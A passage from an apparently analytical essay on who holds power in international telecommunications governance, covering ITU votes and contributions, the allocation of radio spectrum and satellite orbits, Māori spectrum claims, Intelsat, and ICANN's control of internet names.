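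In the ITU, Ethiopia's vote counted as much as Japan's. In trade negotiations, governments exchange access to their markets, and the right to sell telephone service in Japan was worth far more than the right to sell it in Ethiopia. Governments that already held 93 percent of the market needed very little from the rest. Mansouri describes the result as an order "grounded in concessions and market power". She adds that the ITU's own staff advised developing countries on how to restructure their telephone companies and write laws that would attract investors.

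No government had to make an offer at the WTO, and many poor countries got more telephones after they let new companies in, although mobile networks were also becoming cheaper at the time. Even so, developing countries' votes at the ITU now mattered less. They could still outvote the industrial countries there on telephone questions, but the rules on who could sell service and where were now set at the WTO. The ITU still handled radio frequencies and satellite orbits.

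### Who leads after Doha

The ITU's latest plenipotentiary conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Members re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, as secretary-general with 164 of 173 votes cast, as Pham reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. She ran unopposed. In 2022 she beat a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25 and became the first American to hold the post since 1965, according to Communications Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022).

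Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, who had been elected director of the Development Bureau with 101 votes in 2022, unexpectedly lost the post to Nele Leosk of Estonia. Candidates from Bahrain, Japan and France won three other senior posts, so no African holds any of the five. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026), a former American official who managed the handover of ICANN, welcomes the results as leaving democracies in charge of the ITU. That description fits Bahrain, a monarchy, poorly.

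Leosk could hardly have won without the votes of many developing countries, which make up most of the membership. The majority that created the bureau in 1989 therefore does not vote as a bloc when choosing its director. Having a director from a poor country also does not guarantee money for poor countries, so the governments that voted for Leosk may have given up less than the directors' nationalities suggest.

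Members also voted against Russia, one of the 20 founding states at Paris in 1865. Russia sought seats on the Council, which supervises the budget between conferences, and the Radio Regulations Board, which interprets the radio rules, but won neither. The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026) reports that Russia received 58 votes for the Board, against 111 for Azerbaijan's candidate and 70 for Kazakhstan's. As with South Africa in 1965, the majority found it easier to exclude a state than to change what the ITU did.

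African countries kept 13 of the Council's 48 seats, according to allAfrica's *Tanzania Re-Elected to Global Telecoms Governing Body* (2026). The Council can outvote the United States, as it did in 2025 when it voted 25 to 17 to let Shanghai host the 2027 world radio conference. Communications Daily's *US Expected to Seek Reversal of Vote Approving China* (2025) quoted an American consultant who thought a meeting in China would seriously disadvantage the United States.

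### Who pays

The ITU charges its members in contributory units of 318,000 Swiss francs a year, and each state chooses how many to pay. The poorest countries, and a few others with special permission, may choose an eighth or a sixteenth of a unit. The ITU's *Contributory Units* (2026) lists 356 units in all for 2024 to 2027:

| | Votes | Units | Share of member states' contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
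| United States | 1 | 35 | 9.8% |
| Japan | 1 | 30 | 8.4% |
| Germany | 1 | 25 | 7.0% |
| France | 1 | 21 | 5.9% |
| China | 1 | 20 | 5.6% |
| Russia | 1 | 15 | 4.2% |
| All 54 African states | 54 | 21.6 | 6.1% |

African states have 28 percent of the votes and together pay about as much as France. Fifteen states pay 70 percent of the total. Ethiopia, which proposed the Development Bureau, pays a sixteenth of a contributory unit, or just under 20,000 Swiss francs, and the United States pays 560 times as much.

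States choose their own contribution class, so the majority cannot vote to make a rich country pay more, and a rich country can choose to pay less. The ITU is still less exposed to an American departure than UNESCO was in 1984. If the United States left, the other members would have to raise their contributions by about 11 percent to make up for it, compared with a third at UNESCO.

The unit has stayed at 318,000 francs since 2006, while prices in Geneva have risen by 10.5 percent. The ITU's *Draft Financial Plan for 2028-2031* (2026), which went to Doha for a decision, kept the same figure. The secretariat calculated that adjusting the unit for inflation would have brought in another 54.6 million francs over the four years, and it expected to have to cut staff. A freeze appeals to any government that wants a smaller bill, rich or poor, so it is not simply a tool the founders use against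 other members. But it does more harm to countries that rely on the ITU's programmes than to those that could pay for the same work themselves.

Members disagree about the money. The ITU's list of submissions shows that South Africa, Morocco, Nigeria, Senegal and Tanzania sent the 2026 Council a joint paper on how to review and revise the unit. The Council also failed to settle how much to charge for processing satellite filings and left the question to the Doha conference. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended the conference and 158 signed its Final Acts, the texts that record its decisions. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that only authorised ITU users can read the provisional version, and that the closing announcement left out how members had resolved their dispute over reopening the union's telecommunications treaty.

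The ITU's announced priorities include affordable internet access and help for developing countries in building AI skills, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). Agreeing on such aims has been easier than paying for them. In the four years before the draft plan, three world conferences passed resolutions that would cost more than 15 million francs to carry out, none of it budgeted. The secretariat also wanted a regular allocation for its AI work, but the draft plan had no room for one. That work depends mostly on voluntary contributions, as development aid did after 1973.

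## Radio frequencies and satellite orbits: can a resource already handed out be shared again?

Developing countries had a majority at the ITU and could vote for programmes, but they could not make rich members pay for them. Frequencies and satellite positions looked easier to get, because a conference can allocate them without a budget. But by the time most of these countries became independent, others already occupied the most useful ones and had built equipment to use them. A latecomer had to hope that new frequencies or positions would become available, or find a way to move the existing users.

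### Marconi's closed network

The first international fight over radio was about who could talk to whom. Marconi's company equipped ships and shore stations and forbade its operators to exchange messages with anyone using another maker's equipment. A shipowner who wanted to reach Marconi's stations therefore had good reason to buy from Marconi, just as telephone subscribers joined whichever network their customers used.

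Governments held three conferences to stop Marconi's operators from refusing to communicate with ships that used rival systems. Germany, whose manufacturers competed with Marconi, hosted the first in Berlin in 1903. The second, also in Berlin, produced the first radio convention in 1906. ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)* describes an additional agreement that required ships to communicate with each other whatever system they carried. Britain and several other countries did not join that agreement. Codding dates the end of Marconi's practice to the third conference, which opened in London in 1912, less than two months after the Titanic sank.

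This gain passes all three tests of effective authority, since Marconi lost a commercial advantage against its will and never got it back. But the winners were governments and the manufacturers they backed. The governments also had a means of enforcement, because the 1906 delegates had required ship stations to have a government licence.

### The advantage of arriving first

The Berlin delegates also drew up a list of radio stations. Such lists developed into the rule of first come, first served, which protects whoever registers and uses a frequency from interference. Later users must avoid interfering with earlier ones. The rule brings frequencies into use quickly and formally treats all countries alike, but a country with no transmitters has nothing to register.

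In 1947 the ITU's members tried to replace the register with a plan. The register was in chaos because the victors of the Second World War had taken over the defeated countries' frequencies and only some governments had kept registering their stations. At a conference in Atlantic City, the United States persuaded the other members to start an "engineered" list that would give every member enough frequencies for its present and future needs.

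The members requested far more frequencies than were available. According to Codding, India expected radio to be essential to its future and requested many frequencies for later use. The Soviet Union refused to cooperate. Officials had no computers and recorded the requests on long strips of paper, which they allegedly mislaid at one point. The members eventually abandoned the plan.

First come, first served also applies to satellite orbits. A government files a plan with the ITU for a position and a set of frequencies, and later applicants have to coordinate with it, which may mean changing position, reducing power or buying more sophisticated equipment. *Latecomer Cost Handicap*, a mid-1980s study by the economist Levin, tried to work out what this cost them.

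The C-band was the lowest band in general use for satellites and the cheapest to work in. Rain weakens signals more at higher frequencies, so a satellite in the next band up, the Ku-band, could need six times the power, or about three times with better signal processing. An operator could cut the extra cost by accepting a link that worked 99.7 percent of the time instead of 99.9 percent. Many developing countries lie in the rainy tropics, where the outages would be worst, and they resented the prospect of second-class service.

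Levin compared 29 American satellites by cost per transponder-year, the cost of running one relay channel for a year. The four satellites in the higher Ku-band averaged $930,000, and the 25 that worked mostly or wholly in the C-band averaged $386,000. Joseph Pelton estimated that the higher band added no more than about 30 percent to the cost. Over a ten-year life, a satellite with 24 transponders would cost about $131 million more in the Ku-band by Levin's averages, or about $28 million more if the difference were 30 percent.

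The larger figure is weak evidence of a permanent disadvantage. All four Ku-band satellites belonged to one company, and manufacturers were still making Ku-band equipment in small numbers, so part of the gap existed because the band was new and would shrink. Levin had designed statistical tests to separate these effects but had not yet run them.

Latecomers also benefited from research that others had paid for. Intelsat's investment cost per telephone circuit fell from $32,500 a year in 1965 to $662 for the satellites it planned for 1986. Levin doubted that this benefit was decisive, because much of what a firm learns stays inside the firm and helps it keep rivals out. Latecomers had also missed the cheapest time to enter, because once operators packed satellites closer together, newcomers could buy the older, cheaper antennas only as custom orders.

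At a UN space conference in 1982, several developing countries proposed in a draft report that certain developed countries, the first users of the C-band, leave it and pay to open higher frequency bands. The developed countries resisted strongly to protect their investments, and the sponsors withdrew the proposal after Brazil intervened.

### Holding places for later

Geostationary satellites have to stay above the equator. In the Bogotá Declaration of December 1976, Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other equatorial countries claimed sovereignty over the stretches of this orbit above their territory. They argued that the orbit depends on the Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries beneath it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 rules out claims of sovereignty in space. Countries with satellites ignored the declaration, and the equatorial states had no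 way to enforce it. Their one small success came in 1982, when the ITU's members added the "geographical situation of particular countries" to the factors to consider in ensuring fair access to the orbit.

Advance planning, which reserves shares for parties not yet able to use them, did better. A 1977 conference allotted positions for television satellites to countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and Australasia. Developing countries then pressed for the same approach to satellites that carry telephone calls and data. Industrial countries objected that fixed plans would freeze technology. Levin warned that firms launch too early under first come, first served because they fear that rivals will, but that the threat of a plan can also make them hurry to occupy positions before it takes effect.

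The members agreed on the principle in 1985 and wrote the plan at a second session in 1988. Every state received at least one orbital position, with enough frequencies to serve its own territory. The negotiators put these reservations in bands that few satellites used at the time. The busiest parts of the C-band and Ku-band remained first come, first served, so no existing operator had to move.

Few states have put their own satellite in their reserved position. A national satellite costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and most poor countries can rent capacity on someone else's for much less. An unused reservation can also become less useful as other countries file for satellites nearby. In the television plan, a government that fails to object in time counts as having agreed to the added interference. In 2019 an ITU conference gave states whose television positions had been degraded in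 this way priority in applying for replacements.

Tonga, with about 100,000 people, did better under the founders' own first-come rule. Between 1988 and 1990 it applied for 16 geostationary positions, although it had no satellites. Intelsat protested, and Tonga settled for six, which it could lease to foreign operators. Levin had suggested similar arrangements, in which a poor country supplies the position and a foreign company provides the money. His example was Rupert Murdoch's agreement to finance a television satellite in a position belonging to Luxembourg.

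The reservations pass the first test, since developing countries got them despite American opposition. They mostly fail the second, because they changed very little about who operated satellites. The reservations still formally exist, but operators have since moved much of their new investment to orbits that the plan does not cover.

### A million satellites

Most of the large satellite constellations that companies and governments now plan would orbit a few hundred kilometres up, far below the geostationary orbit. They take up no country's reserved position, and ITU rules generally oblige them to protect geostationary satellites from interference. But a company with thousands of low satellites can serve a country without using its reserved position, which makes the reservation less valuable. No comparable plan reserves anything in low orbit. Something similar happened when the two islands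 laid a second cable after the newcomers had won a share of the first.

In low orbit, priority again goes to whoever files first. Forrester (2026) explains in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* that a country needs no rockets to file. It must then deploy 10 percent of the satellites within nine years, half within 12 and all within 14. Meanwhile, anyone else who wants the same orbits and frequencies must coordinate with the earlier filer, even if it has launched nothing. China, which had between 1,300 and 1,900 satellites in orbit, would have to deploy 24,400 to meet the first deadline.

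Other claims are just as far ahead of what anyone has launched. By July 2026 companies had filed for about 1.7 million satellites, while about 14,500 were in orbit (Canales 2026, *1.7 Million Satellites*). That month SpaceX, which already had by far the largest constellation, asked the FCC for permission to launch another 100,000 (Jewett 2026, *SpaceX Files for 100,000-Satellite Gen-3 Constellation*). In November the FCC authorised the company to deploy a million satellites for data centres in space. SpaceX must launch a tenth of them by 2035, about seven times as many as all the satellites in orbit in July.

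China entered this field well after SpaceX and is using the first-come, first-served rule to catch up, as Tonga did. Unlike Tonga, it has the industry to use at least part of what it has claimed. Countries with neither rockets nor money could also file, but they would lose their place when the deadlines arrived.

Astronomers have no satellites to file for, so they have only been able to argue their case. A European Southern Observatory study described by Canales recommended that the FCC cap the total number of satellites at 100,000, because more would ruin observations from the ground. Four months later the FCC approved one million for SpaceX. In Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), the lawyer Gregory Radisic said that national licensing alone should not settle decisions with global consequences. He expected that the ITU and the UN's committee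 on outer space would have to coordinate such decisions, and thought new international rules might be necessary.

### American educators lose the AM band and win elsewhere

National governments can redistribute frequencies without asking other states, as long as this causes no interference abroad. In the United States, colleges were among the first to broadcast on what is now the AM band. The Radio Act of 1927 created a commission to decide who could stay on the air. The commission preferred well-equipped stations with programmes for a general audience, which in practice meant commercial stations, and it assigned many colleges poor frequencies or limited hours. Rivals could also challenge a station's licence repeatedly, and each defence cost money. The number of college stations fell by about half in a few years.

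Educators and their allies tried to reverse this in 1934, when Congress was writing the law that set up the FCC. Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed to cancel every existing licence, reassign the frequencies and give a quarter of them to non-profit stations. The Senate rejected the amendment by 42 votes to 23. Congress told the FCC to study the idea instead, and the FCC concluded that educators could ask commercial stations for airtime.

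Eleven years later educators got much of what they wanted, in a different band. When the FCC opened a new range of frequencies for FM radio in 1945, it reserved 20 channels at the bottom of the range for non-commercial education. In 1952, when it planned television channels for the whole country, it reserved 242 of 2,053 local assignments for education. Frieda Hennock, the first woman on the commission, had campaigned for the television reservations against commercial broadcasters who said educators would leave the channels empty.

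The broadcasters were right for some years, since only about 50 educational television stations were on the air by 1960. But two-thirds of the reserved channels were in the higher UHF band, where, as Levin notes, a station needed far more signal power than on the older VHF channels to give the same quality. Most television sets could not receive UHF until a 1962 law required manufacturers to include it.

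Few people had FM receivers in 1945, but FM overtook AM in audience in the late 1970s, and the educational stations still had their reserved channels. In 2025 Congress cancelled the federal funding that had helped to fill those channels, but the reservation remains. Educators had a voice at the FCC but never gained authority over it. They did get the right to run their own stations.

### Minority owners in a full market

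Black and other minority broadcasters arrived after the FCC had licensed most of the valuable stations, so they usually had to buy one from its owner. Levin observes that latecomers to AM radio and VHF television paid inflated prices as the bands filled up. Minorities owned less than 1 percent of American stations in 1978, when the FCC adopted a policy to help them.

The policy worked mainly by encouraging owners to sell to minority buyers, since those who did could defer tax on the profit. If a station that cost $2 million was worth $10 million and the tax rate was 28 percent, a normal sale would leave the owner with $7.76 million. Selling to a minority buyer for $9 million would save the buyer $1 million and, with the tax deferred, leave the owner with the full $9 million for the time being. An owner in danger of losing a licence could also sell to a minority buyer at no more than 75 percent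 of the market value. Minority applicants for new licences received some preference.

By 1986 minorities owned 2.1 percent of more than 11,000 stations. The Supreme Court upheld the preferences by five votes to four in 1990, in *Metro Broadcasting v. FCC*. Congress ended the tax deferral in 1995, after the media company Viacom planned to use it in a very large sale of cable systems. Two months later the Supreme Court ruled in *Adarand Constructors v. Peña* that federal racial preferences must meet the strictest constitutional standard, and overruled the 1990 decision on that point. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own, and large groups bid up prices.

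In the FCC's counts over the past decade, members of racial minorities have controlled only a few percent of full-power commercial television stations. The policy let most existing owners stay until they chose to sell, so it could add minority owners only as fast as stations came up for sale. It also ended before it had changed the overall share much.

### Māori claims in New Zealand

Māori claims to radio spectrum began in 1984 with an unsuccessful bid for New Zealand's third national television channel. The claimants say that radio spectrum is one of the *taonga*, or treasures, that the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 promised Māori they could keep. The Waitangi Tribunal, which inquires into breaches of the treaty, supported such a claim in 1999, but the government declined its recommendations, which are usually not binding. An appendix to the *Memorandum of Understanding on Radio Spectrum*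 (2022), published by MBIE, the ministry that manages the spectrum, gives this history.

In 1990, Māori claimants in New Zealand were briefly able to block the government's planned auction of AM and FM licences. They objected that the government had reserved too few frequencies for Māori language and culture, but it refused to wait for the Waitangi Tribunal's report. Most of the judges in the Court of Appeal found that the minister could not reasonably go ahead without it. When the auction took place, the government set aside more FM frequencies for Māori across the country.

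Māori gained less from mobile telephony at first. After the government auctioned 3G frequencies over the Tribunal's objections, it gave a Māori trust NZ$5 million. By 2008 the trust had acquired a fifth of what became the mobile operator 2degrees. A dispute over 4G ended with a NZ$30 million fund for digital technology. MBIE's *Engagement on reallocation of radio spectrum for mobile use* (2025), a paper for the Cabinet, acknowledges that past governments rejected the Tribunal's findings but provided some spectrum or money.

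The government agreed to give Māori a share of the spectrum when 5G arrived. A memorandum of February 2022 committed it to allocate 20 percent of all future commercial spectrum, including spectrum that came up for renewal, to a Māori body at no cost. Te Ao Māori News' *Crown signs over quarter share of 5G spectrum to Māori* (2023) reported that ministers allocated 100 of the 400 megahertz in the main new 5G band that year. By late 2025 Māori held 175 megahertz, or 19 percent of the country's mid-band spectrum, the range that carries most mobile data.

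These holdings rest on a memorandum that is not legally binding and that either side can end with 60 days' notice. In it, the government still denies that spectrum is a *taonga*. In Waatea News' *Spectrum deal falls short for claimant son* (2022), the son of the 1999 claimant complained that the deal did not acknowledge everything the Tribunal had found. Both sides expected a law to create a permanent Māori spectrum body, but work on it stalled after a change of government, according to The Spinoff's *Who gets to decide what happens to assets* (2026).

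The next allocation, which covers rights in two mobile bands that expire in 2028 and 2030, is testing the promise. In MBIE's *Approach to expiring or unused rights for national mobile services* (2026), the minister proposed to renew about 70 percent of the rights that the two largest operators, Spark and One NZ, hold in these bands. The Māori company Tū Ātea would keep all of its 25 megahertz in the lower band, but only if it agrees on a price with the government. If the talks fail, the government can give the frequencies to someone else.

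A fifth of both bands would be 57 megahertz, or more than 40 after subtracting the parts for defence and local services. The government could answer that it gave Māori more than a fifth of the 5G band, and that the memorandum allows the share to average out over time. That would not justify the price, because the memorandum promised the spectrum at no cost.

Tū Ātea also depends on its competitors to reach customers. It has given Spark exclusive use of 20 megahertz of its 5G spectrum for 18 years, as TelecomDrive's *Spark partners with Tū Ātea to secure exclusive rights* reports. The deal brings Spark's holding in that band to 100 megahertz. One NZ and 2degrees now want to combine their radio networks. Bennett (2026), in *RanCo*, a newsletter on New Zealand telecoms, reports that Tū Ātea fears the joint company could act as a gatekeeper. At present either operator can decide alone to carry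 a Tū Ātea service on its network, but the joint company would have to agree as well.

The company has tried to become less dependent on the state. It took NZ$14.25 million from the government in 2023 to buy a telecommunications firm, according to MBIE's *Media Communications Portfolio Budget 2025 Initiatives*, and it now expects about NZ$50 million in annual revenue. Its outgoing chief executive, Antony Royal, told The Spinoff that it did not want to argue for its budget every year as governments changed. He also accepted the criticism that such bodies can put growth ahead of the people they serve. Māori have never agreed on who should choose the leaders of a company that holds assets for all of them, so most have no more direct say over this spectrum than before.

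### New bands and occupied ones

Outsiders have done better where a band was opening than where others already used it:

| Outsiders | State of the band | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| ITU members seeking a planned list, 1947 | Occupied | Nothing, since the plan failed |
| Developing countries, 1982 | Occupied C-band | Nothing |
| Developing countries, 1985–88 | Little used | A position for every state |
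| American educators, 1934 | Occupied AM band | Nothing |
| American educators, 1945 and 1952 | New FM and television channels | 20 FM channels and 242 television assignments |
| American minority owners, 1978–95 | Mostly occupied | 2.1% of stations by 1986 |
| Māori, 3G and 4G auctions | New | Money and a stake in an operator |
| Māori, 5G | New | A quarter of the main band |
| Māori, 2026 | Occupied, rights expiring | 25 megahertz, if the price is agreed |

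One explanation is that nobody has to give up frequencies they already use when a band opens. The founders lose the chance to use part of the band, but they have no customers or equipment there yet. Places won early also count for more, as in the urn model.

A less flattering explanation is that founders give up what they think is worthless. That fits the reserved satellite positions and may fit FM in 1945, but it does not fit 5G in New Zealand, where mobile operators wanted the same frequencies immediately. A new band also does not guarantee latecomers a share. The Tribunal supported Māori over 3G, but they still did not get as much as they sought, and low Earth orbit has filled up with claims with nothing reserved for latecomers.

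Governments sometimes clear occupied bands, and those who gain tend to be rich. In the 1990s the FCC moved microwave users out of frequencies around 1.9 gigahertz to make room for a new generation of mobile phones. *Allocation of the Radio Spectrum*, a 1993 law note, describes the users on the losing side, including electric utilities that had to leave and amateur radio operators who had already lost more than 100 megahertz. Mobile companies were latecomers too, but they had a service that millions of people would pay for.

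An article in The American Interest proposes sharing already assigned spectrum more often, through auctions. The government would sell the right to use the gaps in a band, and existing users could stay or accept payment from the buyer to upgrade or leave. The author believes that most useful American spectrum still has the allocation regulators gave it in 1927 or was allocated later by the same method, and blames officials for protecting established firms. Auctions could free frequencies that nobody uses well, but they would not help a school or a poor country that cannot bid, and the payment would go to whoever got there first. Levin suggested instead that the ITU auction the rights to orbital positions and spend the proceeds on telecommunications in poor countries, but no conference has adopted that.

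New Zealand's spectrum rights also end after at most 20 years, which gives outsiders another chance to get some. The minister used the expiry to offer 30 megahertz to 2degrees, which had none in either band. He still let the incumbents keep most of their spectrum, arguing that taking more would disrupt services and investment. An end date gives a government the legal power to reallocate spectrum, but customers' reliance on the existing holders is still a reason not to.

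Lunar frequencies are now opening up in the same way. On 26 November 2026 the ITU's Doha conference adopted a resolution on frequencies for lunar exploration, proposed by China, Russia and Brazil and the first of its kind, according to 中华网's *我国主导推动ITU通过月球探索决议 频谱治理开启新篇章* (2026). The resolution gives no country its own band, and the ITU's radio sector will study how missions can share frequencies without interference. By that date, ten of the ITU's 194 members had filed for lunar satellite networks.

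## Satellites and internet names: does the ability to leave decide who governs?

Radio frequencies and orbits came under a union that governments had founded decades earlier. The United States largely designed two newer bodies, Intelsat for satellites and ICANN for internet names. Together they are a good test of Lipscy's theory, which implies that founders should share power over satellites, where leaving is easy, and keep it over names, where leaving is hard.

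### Intelsat: a majority won and then sold

In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a satellite system with foreign partners. Under an interim agreement of August 1964, each member's investment, and so its vote, was based on its expected share of traffic. Comsat managed the system and began with 61 percent of the votes, and the agreement guaranteed that it would keep more than half however many countries joined. Major decisions also needed the support of other members holding 12.5 percent of the votes, about a third of those Comsat did not hold.

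The Americans could ask for so much because no other Western country could launch a communications satellite. But a satellite call needs a ground station at each end, and European post offices owned the far end of the busiest routes. They accepted Comsat's majority only as a temporary arrangement.

The permanent agreement of 1971 capped any member's vote on the Board of Governors at 40 percent and ended Comsat's management role by 1979. Katkin explains that each country had one vote in the two upper bodies, but the Board bought the satellites and set the prices, and votes there still depended on how much each member used the system. By 1999 the United States accounted for 22 percent of the traffic and held 22 percent of the votes.

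Europe had few good alternatives to Intelsat in 1971, so the ability to leave probably was not the main reason for this concession. France and West Germany were building an experimental satellite, Symphonie, but they needed an American rocket, and the United States agreed to launch it in 1974 only if it did not compete with Intelsat. Europe's own rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979. American negotiators may have expected it, but the Europeans' bargaining power in 1971 probably came more from the ground stations.

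When alternatives to Intelsat arrived, the United States made the boldest use of them. Intelsat's members could veto a rival system that would do Intelsat "significant economic harm", though Katkin doubts that they could have enforced a veto. They approved regional systems in Europe, South-East Asia and the Middle East. In November 1984 President Reagan declared that the national interest required separate satellite systems. Two months later all 108 other members supported a resolution against separate systems between the United States and Europe. The FCC licensed them anyway, and the American company PanAmSat launched the first in 1988.

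By 1999 Intelsat owned 17 of more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit, and fibre-optic cables carried three times as many American overseas calls as satellites did. Competitors complained that Intelsat paid no taxes and that nobody could sue it. Its managers complained that it had to serve every point on the globe and negotiate each decision among 143 members. In 2000 Congress passed a law that could restrict Intelsat's American business unless it became a private company. In 2001 the members transferred the satellites to a company with American licences, in which they held shares. Private investors bought the company in 2005 for $5 billion.

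The other members had therefore been able to outvote the United States for almost thirty years, and they lost that power once the founder no longer needed the organisation. They kept the sale money and a guarantee of service. A small treaty body, which owns no satellites, supervises contracts that oblige the company to serve poor countries at no more than the old rates. Katkin expected the obligation to survive a bankruptcy. The company went bankrupt in 2020 but kept its satellites running. In 2025 it was bought by SES, a satellite operator that grew out of Luxembourg's reserved orbital position. The Luxembourg state still holds a large block of SES's votes, so a very small country ended up with a share in the consortium's old fleet.

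### Why a second root is worth so little

Suppose someone in Nairobi types "example.org" into a browser. Her internet provider runs a computer called a resolver, which finds the number behind a name. The resolver first queries a root server to find which computers handle "org" names, then queries one of them to find out where "example.org" is. It may store the root server's answer for two days, so it seldom has to query the root again.

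The root zone lists fewer than 1,500 top-level names and takes up about as much space as a digital photograph. Anyone can copy it, edit the copy and run a root server, but it is hard to persuade other people to point their resolvers to the new version. In the 1990s a few enthusiasts ran alternative roots with extra top-level names, including "biz". ICANN added its own "biz" in 2001, and the same address could then lead to two different sites, depending on which root an internet provider used. Nearly all providers used ICANN's, so hardly anyone could reach addresses in the older "biz".

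A country faces the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a country with 5 percent of the world's internet users starts its own root. If it leaves out ICANN's names, its people lose access to the rest of the internet. If it copies them all and adds 100 of its own, its people lose nothing, but only one internet user in 20 can reach the new names, and the country still relies on ICANN for all the others. Engineers regard a single root as a basic requirement. The first principle in ICANN's *The Root Server System Governance Structure* (2026) is that a global internet needs one set of names that is unique worldwide.

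Leaving is more practical for names that people use mainly to reach their compatriots. By 2006 Chinese providers were offering names ending in the Chinese characters for "China", "company" and "network", although ICANN's root included none of these endings. ICANN agreed in 2009 to admit country names in scripts other than Latin, and the first ones, for Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Russia, went live in May 2010. China's followed that summer. ICANN had other reasons to act, since billions of people do not write in Latin letters, but it conceded on the one kind of name for which a separate system could work.

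### From Jon Postel to ICANN

Until 1998, Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who worked under US government contracts, had the most say over the root. He also chose the organisations that ran the root servers. Huston (2025), in *The Governance of the Root of the DNS*, recalls that Postel seemed to look for interest, competence and a spread of locations. These organisations signed no contracts and were not paid. The system had room for only 13 server names because the message listing them had to fit into 512 bytes.

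Names became big business in 1995, when Network Solutions, which registered "com" names under an agreement with the US government, began charging $50 a year for each. Postel backed a plan to add seven top-level names and let companies around the world compete to sell them. Supporters signed the plan in Geneva in 1997, with the ITU's secretary-general as its official custodian. The US government opposed it, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright complained that the ITU's staff had acted without the members' authority.

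On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of eight root servers and asked them to copy the root zone from his computer instead of from Network Solutions. All eight agreed. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, told him to reverse the change. Postel did so within days and described it as a test. For about a week, Postel had controlled most of the root without any formal authority, because the operators trusted him.

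The Clinton administration had meanwhile proposed to reorganise the naming system through American regulation. After the European Union and others objected, it decided in June 1998 to ask for a new private non-profit with an international board. That non-profit, ICANN, registered in California in September. Postel, its intended chief technical officer, died two weeks later.

US officials planned to withdraw by September 2000 but stayed 16 years longer, keeping control in two ways. ICANN handled changes to the root under a contract with the Commerce Department, and Network Solutions, which the American company Verisign bought in 2000, could not publish a change without the department's approval.

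### The election of 2000

ICANN's original design gave nearly half the board's seats to directors whom ordinary internet users would choose. In October 2000 it held a worldwide online election for five of them, one for each region:

| Region | Votes cast |
|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 17,745 |
| Europe | 11,309 |
| North America | 3,449 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1,402 |
| Africa | 130 |

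Two of the winners were critics of ICANN. North Americans elected Karl Auerbach, an engineer, and Europeans elected Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. Auerbach had a vote on the board but had to sue ICANN before he could inspect its records freely. He won in a Californian court in 2002.

By then the board was already ending the experiment. ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued that worldwide elections were unworkable. The low turnout supported his argument. Only 130 people had chosen one continent's director, so a company or government could easily have signed up enough staff to win. But ICANN could have tried to improve the elections, and many of the directors who abolished them had not been elected by users. The elected directors left in 2003. Users' groups got one voting seat back in 2010, through a much less direct process.

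### Governments as advisers

Governments other than the American one have had a place in ICANN from the beginning through its Governmental Advisory Committee, which has no vote on the board. If the board rejects the committee's advice, it has to explain why and look for a compromise. Since 2016 it has also needed 60 percent of its votes to reject advice given by consensus, meaning without a formal objection from any government. Any single member, including the United States, can therefore prevent the 60 percent requirement from applying by formally objecting.

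Governments used the committee to block Amazon, the large American retailer, from getting the internet name "amazon", but only for a few years. The company applied for the name in 2012, and Brazil and Peru, whose territory includes much of the Amazon basin, objected. The United States stood aside in 2013, which allowed the committee to advise against the application, and ICANN rejected it the next year. Amazon won an independent review in 2017. After talks between the company and the governments failed, ICANN let the company have the name, which entered the root in 2020.

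African governments did better with "africa". ICANN's rules for the 2012 round required an applicant for a continent's name to have the support of at least 60 percent of its governments. The African Union backed a South African non-profit, which got the name. Sophia Bekele, who founded a rival applicant, DotConnectAfrica, gives her account in CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*. Her company won an independent review in 2015, when a panel found that ICANN had broken its own bylaws, but it still did not get "africa". Bekele has an obvious interest in the matter, but she has a second example in "web". Afilias, an Irish company, also won a review against ICANN and did not get the name. It started another case under the name Altanovo and withdrew it in July 2026. In Bekele's account, ICANN argued that the reviewers had no power to order the steps that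 would have given the company the name.

### Country codes, where governments took charge

Among internet names, governments gained the most control over the two-letter ones for countries, such as "fr" and "ke". Postel used an international standard list to avoid disputes about which places deserved one. He wrote in 1994 that his office was not "in the business of deciding what is and what is not a country". He entrusted each name to someone who asked for it and seemed capable, often a university computer scientist. Most governments took no notice until the names became valuable or politically important.

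In Australia, Robert Elz of the University of Melbourne had run "au" since 1986, largely as a volunteer. In 2001 ICANN transferred it, without his agreement, to a new body that the government supported. In South Africa, a 2002 law put "za" under an authority whose directors a minister appoints. Mike Lawrie, the volunteer who ran the name, responded by moving the master file out of the country. The new authority took over in 2004.

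Such governments can set the rules and prices for their own country's names, and ICANN cannot overrule them. This passes the second and third tests of effective authority. Whether it passes the first depends on who counts as the founder. Governments acted against the wishes of the first managers, but the American government had little reason to resist, and in 2005 it publicly accepted that other governments had legitimate interests in their own country's names.

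National law worked because the managers lived under it. The government of Niue, a Pacific island with fewer than 2,000 people, lacked this power over "nu" because an American businessman had obtained the name in 1997. Addresses ending in "nu" sold well in Sweden, where *nu* means "now". Niue has been trying to get the name back since about 2000, and in 2018 it sued the Swedish foundation that had taken over running it.

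The names can also earn small places a lot of money. Tuvalu leased out "tv" and used some of the income to pay for joining the United Nations. Anguilla, a British territory with about 16,000 people, earned roughly $32 million from "ai" in 2023, more than a fifth of its government's revenue. Both places got their codes without doing anything, because they were already on the list that Postel borrowed.

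### The summits and the Dubai treaty

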